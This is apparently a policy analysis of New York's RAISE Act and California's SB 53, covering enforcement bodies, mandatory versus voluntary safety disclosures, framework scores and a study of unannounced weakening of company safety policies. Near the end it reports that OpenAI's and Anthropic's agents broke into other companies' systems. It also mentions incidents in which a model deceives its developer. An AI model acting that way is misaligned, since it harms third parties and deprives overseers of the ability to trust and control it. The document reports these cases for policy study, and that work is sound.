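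DIGIT receives the filings, penalises companies that fail to register or pay, and can write binding rules. The unit handles lawsuits against the same companies over more serious violations, and it can propose policies but not write binding rules.

Under this division of work, the unit's lawyers can compare frameworks with transparency reports, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's in California, because both are public. But they will see confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries only if DIGIT passes them on or they obtain them through an investigation. Because DIGIT will read each filing first, its staff will in practice decide which problems reach the lawyers early.

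The Attorney General has one source of information of her own, a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development. Her office issued an alert about it in September, according to Spangler. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections like those in SB 53, so a worker who uses the portal would have to rely on other laws against retaliation.

The unit will work on more than frontier models. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) places it in the Economic Justice Division and lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's subjects. The unit will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images made with AI. These laws are likely to produce many more complaints from the public than the RAISE Act, whose definition of catastrophic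 risk excludes most everyday harm. The unit could spend little time on the RAISE Act unless DIGIT sends it cases.

### What New York will learn that California does not

Most of the safety information New York receives will duplicate what companies publish or file for California. Anthropic already says its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses the RAISE Act, among other requirements, and Davis Polk advises developers to reuse their SB 53 work.

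| Information | What California has | What New York will add |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Documents on companies' websites | Usually the same documents |
| Internal-use summaries | Filings with Cal OES | A second filing, which DIGIT can share with the Attorney General |
| Critical safety incidents | Reports within 15 days | Reports of the same kinds of incident within 72 hours |
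| Incident reports filed under an approved federal standard | No copies required | Copies for DIGIT |
| Companies that count as large frontier developers | No public register | A published list of those that have filed |
| Owners and official contacts | No filing | The disclosure statement |

The list of companies may be the most useful addition for outsiders. The two states use the same thresholds for computing and revenue, so a company that registers in New York will find it hard to argue that SB 53 does not apply to it. The list could show whether Microsoft and Amazon consider themselves covered, which their safety policies leave unclear. A missing name will be harder to interpret, because the company might not have trained a large enough model, might claim that it doesn't operate one in New York, or might be breaking the law.

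New York will also receive incident reports sooner than California. If the RAISE Act had applied in July and the Hugging Face intrusion had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 22 or 23 July, instead of early August under California's deadline. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily on 21 July, so the earlier deadline would have made little difference, but it would matter more for a company unwilling to disclose voluntarily.

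New York defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California, but DIGIT doesn't have to interpret them the same way. If it took a broad view of when a model deceives its developer, it could receive reports that companies don't send to California.

Critics consider the second set of filings wasteful. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argued in January that two state laws aimed at the same models and risks create friction without making policy more coherent. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation".

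The Center for Data Innovation wrote its criticism before the March amendment, which replaced most of New York's original text with California's wording. Some duplication remains, but companies of this size can send an existing summary to a second office with little work, and the thresholds exempt small developers from both the summaries and registration. The criticism would be stronger if DIGIT used its rulemaking power to demand a different format or different tests, since companies would then have to do the work twice.

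An equivalent federal standard could remove some of the duplication, and Illinois would accept one too, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). But Davis Polk found no federal incident-reporting standard that a state could approve.

### Sharing confidential reports with other states

Another way to use the filings is to let more states read them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan starts from the risk posed by models that companies use only internally, and gives the July intrusion as the example.

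New York is well placed to try this because DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator. State financial regulators already share a licensing registry, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, for mortgage lenders and other finance companies. Under New York's banking law, in Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes*, material disclosed to the registry keeps its confidentiality and legal privilege. DIGIT may share its confidential filings with "other governmental entities", which could include agencies in other states.

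Even so, several legal problems could arise if New York used that registry:

- **The confidentiality rule comes from mortgage law.** A court might not extend it to reports about AI models, which have nothing to do with licensing lenders.
- **The receiving state's records law may differ.** New York's public-records exemption does not bind another state. A journalist could request New York's copy from an agency elsewhere that has no similar exemption.
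- **New York's own exemption has a drafting error.** The wrong section number is probably harmless while the internal-use summaries stay in DIGIT, but it would give opponents an argument against sending them elsewhere.
- **California may be unable to reciprocate.** SB 53 has no express provision allowing Cal OES to pass on internal-use summaries, so the exchange might run in only one direction.

There is also a practical difficulty, because the offices that handle AI reports in other states are not financial regulators. Cal OES is an emergency agency, and so is the office that will administer Illinois's law, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. These offices would need access to a system built for other agencies, or a financial regulator in each state would have to forward the reports.

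States without a frontier AI law would gain the most from sharing. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August had to ask the company to preserve its records, and they had no right to a report under SB 53. Sharing could also help New York and California check whether a company had told them both the same thing, if California found a lawful way to take part.

Each additional recipient, however, increases the risk that details of a company's monitoring and security will leak. Developers might respond by writing shorter and vaguer summaries. Neither state's law sets minimum contents for a summary, so DIGIT would probably need to set them by regulation before sharing the summaries widely.

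## Whether the required disclosures differ from voluntary ones

Leading AI companies published safety policies and system cards before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first such safety policy in September 2023, after METR proposed the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

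Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made in Seoul, and some broke them. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research organisation SaferAI lists six signatories that had not published a policy, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. It also notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although xAI's policy promised to share evaluation results.

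The voluntary policies went further than SB 53 in one respect. METR found that nine of the twelve had conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews risks before deploying a model, but not when it would halt deployment or development.

### What the law added

| Disclosure | Before 2026 | What SB 53 added | What stayed the same |
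|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one | Duties to publish it, cover ten subjects, review it yearly, justify material changes and follow it | Each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards |
| Report on a new model | Leading developers usually issued a system card, but could skip or delay it | A deadline, the day of release; basic facts about the model; summaries of risk assessments | A system card is enough, and the company decides how deep it goes |
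| Risks from internal use | Passages in public documents, at the company's choice | A confidential summary for Cal OES, by default every three months | The company decides what to assess, and the public sees only what it volunteers |
| Incidents | Voluntary announcements | Confidential reports on four kinds of incident | The public still learns about incidents mainly from companies and their victims |
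| Concerns raised by staff | Detailed protections in a few policies, such as Anthropic's and Microsoft's | Legal protection from retaliation and a compulsory anonymous channel | Most concerns probably still go to the employer first |

The law mainly made the public documents mandatory. If xAI released another model the way it released Grok 4, and that model passed the computing threshold, the company would now be breaking the law and could face a penalty.

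The overlap with existing practice was largely a political choice. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, European rules and voluntary schemes. All nine had companies write and publish a safety framework, and assess and mitigate risks. The state bills that stayed close to industry practice became law, while the strictest failed. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York legislators also dropped it from the RAISE Act.

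### Two system cards from OpenAI

OpenAI released similar coding models shortly before and after SB 53 took effect. It published the card for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and the card for its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Policy OpenAI applied | Preparedness Framework | Preparedness Framework |
| Cybersecurity rating | Very capable, but below High | Treated as High, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
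| Safeguards described | Training against harmful tasks and hidden instructions; isolated working environments; limits on network access | Also monitoring of the model's use inside OpenAI |
| If OpenAI broke the policy | A broken voluntary promise | A possible violation of state law |

The later card covers more, probably because of the model's rating rather than SB 53. OpenAI rated the second model High, so it had to discuss the safeguards that its own framework attaches to that rating, and it would have had the same reason to do so without the law. Comparing only two cards also can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of a more capable model.

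The main change was the one in the last row of the table. In February, The Midas Project could allege that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its framework. Two months earlier, it could have used the same facts only to accuse OpenAI of breaking a voluntary commitment.

SB 53 may also make it riskier for a company to rely on its older system cards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 11 December for the general-purpose model GPT-5.2, describes the company's approach to safeguards as largely the same as in two earlier cards. Under SB 53, a transparency report must summarize the risk assessments and the other steps taken for that model, so referring readers to older cards for this material might not be enough.

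### Independent scores for the frameworks

SaferAI scored the twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two others reviewed all 780 scores. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

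Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 percent, which means companies could have written much stronger policies using only existing provisions. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

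These scores are mainly a baseline from before the law. SaferAI scored only written commitments, so a company with careful practices but few written commitments would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third. For Anthropic, it scored the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the new Frontier Compliance Framework written for SB 53, because it considered the voluntary policy "more comprehensive".

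The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the American companies' results beside SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI score for its policy | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Index grade for its framework, July 2026 |
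|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | D |

The overall grades changed little in the law's first five months, apart from xAI's. They are a poor test of SB 53 because they also cover subjects such as privacy and chatbot safety. The July edition added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to harm, which could lower a company's grade even if its disclosures had not changed. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly criticised OpenAI's compliance with the law.

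The Future of Life Institute's Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies and xAI also published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. SB 53 allows companies to weaken or drop the pledge to pause, one of the most consequential commitments in these documents, because the law doesn't require such a pledge.

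Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

### Changes that companies do not announce

A company can weaken a framework without most readers noticing, because few people compare versions line by line. "Silent Revision" (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often this has happened in the twelve companies' policies since 2023.

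Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. A change counts as material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and put it in one of three groups:

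- **Announced.** A reader of the account would learn that the commitment changed, and in which direction. Meta's changelog entry on its high-risk threshold, for example, gave both the old consequence and the new one.
- **Partially announced.** The account mentions the commitment or its general type, but not how it changed. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework, when it was halving the frequency.
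- **Silent.** The account doesn't identify the change at all. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

The companies had published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The silent share was 64 percent if partial announcements are counted as silent, and 30 percent if they are not.

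| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakened or removed, excluding additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
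| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the silent share because there was no account to compare the changes with. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict figure to about 71 percent and the lenient one to about 43 percent.

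#### Whether commitments got weaker

Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of which came from Meta's April revision. With those included, weakenings and removals made up just under half of all material changes.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear how the commitment had changed. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog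 may be keenest to describe what they added.

#### How reliable the figures are

The AI model Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed about a third of the results individually. Later checks also relied on Claude models, so no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the answer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

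The models agreed well on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the company had announced it. When two models checked a sample of fifty commitments, agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because the models drew the line between "announced" and "partially announced" differently.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict share fell only from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient share fell from 53 to 30 percent. If all the changes in a section of a policy are counted as one, and that one counts as announced when the company announced any of them, the strict and lenient shares drop to 49 and 20 percent. No similar study of other industries exists, so it's hard to judge whether these figures are unusually high.

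The main finding holds despite these doubts. On the measures Zhu reports, a reader who relied on a company's account would miss many changes or learn only their general subject.

#### Before and after SB 53

Zhu split the eight revisions by whether the new version came out before or after 1 January 2026. The strict silent share rose from 60 percent for the three earlier revisions to 67 percent for the five later ones, and the lenient share rose from 23 to 35 percent. Across all twelve revisions, including xAI's, the share of changes that weakened existing commitments fell from 78 to 72 percent.

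There is no sign that the law made revisions more transparent, but eight revisions are too few to show that it made them less transparent. Some revisions in the later group may also fall outside the law. Anthropic's February revision changed its voluntary policy, not its SB 53 framework, and Naver, a South Korean company, is not known to be covered. The other three revisions, by Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have a combined strict share of 66 percent, although Microsoft may not be covered either.

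xAI had declared the previous version of its framework compliant with SB 53, so its June revision tests the law most directly, but without a published account it has no silent share.

### Why justifying a revision does not require listing the changes

When a company materially modifies its framework, California requires a justification explaining why the company made the change. The justification doesn't have to identify each thing that changed.

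Anthropic explained its February revision in more than 14,000 words, including at length why it was giving up its commitments to pause unilaterally. Even so, Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes were unannounced on the strict reading. These included the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. SB 53 did not govern that document, but a similar explanation of changes to a framework it does govern would almost certainly satisfy the law.

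Another gap, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), is that SB 53 does not define a material modification. A company can decide that a small change of wording isn't material and publish no justification. Many of the changes in Zhu's study were this small, such as replacing "will" with "may". SaferAI found several such changes in the policies that Google DeepMind and xAI revised in 2025. For instance, Google DeepMind's policy had named three internal councils that would review its decisions, but the revised version refers instead to an "appropriate governance function".

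The European code of practice requires slightly more. Its signatories must send each framework update to the European AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu thinks a general summary would satisfy that rule as well.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a copy of the document with all the edits marked, would do most of this automatically. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most revisions of its voluntary policy, though not for the large one in February. The one Zhu checked marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries omitted two of them on the strict reading. However, a redline doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones or show whether they strengthen or weaken the commitment.

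The burden on companies would be small, because they know what they have changed. Without the duty, anyone can compare two public versions, but only while someone has a copy of the earlier one, and Anthropic has withdrawn three versions of its statutory framework. The Midas Project already keeps a log of unannounced edits to AI companies' policies, which could be an argument that the duty is unnecessary, but such a log also depends on copies of earlier versions.

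### Whether the law prevents quiet abandonment

When it published its compliance framework in December 2025, Anthropic argued that SB 53 formalised practices responsible companies already followed and kept companies from abandoning them "quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that opposed using SB 53 as a model for federal law, argued that a company could drop any commitment quickly "simply by publishing an updated policy".

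These two claims are compatible. Anthropic was referring to practices such as publishing a framework and a system card, which a covered company can no longer stop. The advocacy group was referring to what the framework promises, which a company can change whenever it likes. The first year offers three useful cases:

| Case | Was it quiet? | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its commitments to pause, February 2026 | No, the company explained it at length | Nothing, because the policy is voluntary |
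| Microsoft reviews its framework half as often, February 2026 | Partly, the changelog mentions an adjustment | Allowed it, since the law requires only a yearly review |
| xAI removes its numerical risk limits, June 2026 | Yes, with no known explanation | Required a justification, but no penalty is public |

The law did not prevent any of these changes. The xAI case most weakens Anthropic's argument, because xAI had declared itself covered and then appears to have abandoned measurable commitments without explanation. If the Attorney General acted on the case, Anthropic's argument would look much stronger.

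Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that companies set their own standards. It argued that the law would let a large company write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. No major developer has published anything like that, but companies had published serious policies before the law too, so reputation may explain this better than SB 53 does. The group contrasted California's law with the RAISE Act, which then required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models posing unreasonable risks. New York adopted most of California's wording in March, so that contrast no longer holds.

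The group's objection that nobody systematically verifies compliance is harder to answer. Both public allegations against OpenAI so far came from a watchdog that read the company's documents, and neither has led to a public finding. An outsider can catch a contradiction between two published documents, but can't tell whether a company ran a test properly or followed its internal procedures.

Still, a company that such a watchdog accuses of breaking its framework has to consider a possible penalty under the law, which it did not under the Seoul commitments. A misleading answer could be a further violation. CSIS notes that the Seoul commitments also lacked whistleblower protections. SB 53 includes them, which makes it safer for an employee to report what outsiders can't see.

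The same legal risk also gives companies a reason to draft vaguely. Anthropic's and xAI's statutory frameworks are both less specific on some points than their earlier texts, although European rules may also explain this. If companies keep their most specific promises in voluntary documents, the law will cover the least informative version of their commitments.

### Public documents, confidential filings and voluntary accounts

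How much the law adds depends on the kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Would companies have made it anyway? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and system cards | Mostly yes, judging by what they published before 2026 | Anyone, by comparing a company's documents with one another |
| Internal-use summaries | Probably not as a regular report to a state | Cal OES, from whatever the company sends |
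| Critical safety incident reports | Unclear, since no filing is publicly known | Cal OES |
| Voluntary accounts of incidents | Yes, since the companies chose to publish them | Anyone, as far as the company gives access to evidence |

The internal-use summaries are the most clearly new disclosure. Before 2026, a developer could assess the risks of an unreleased model without telling any government. Now it has to send California a summary of that assessment. This requirement probably changes companies' behaviour more than any other in the law, but outsiders can't confirm that because they don't know how many companies have filed summaries or what they wrote.

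Voluntary accounts of incidents have been far more informative than anything SB 53 is known to have produced. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. California legislators used the same disclosures to argue for a stronger law. A confidential report to Cal OES would not by itself have allowed either response.

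Voluntary disclosures are the easiest for a company to withhold, as OpenAI did when it stayed silent about the German website. SB 53 reduces this problem only for the few kinds of incident it covers.

Cal OES could publish a yearly count of the internal-use summaries it receives and of the companies that sent them. This would at least show whether developers are complying with the part of the law that has no voluntary equivalent, without exposing any company's secrets.
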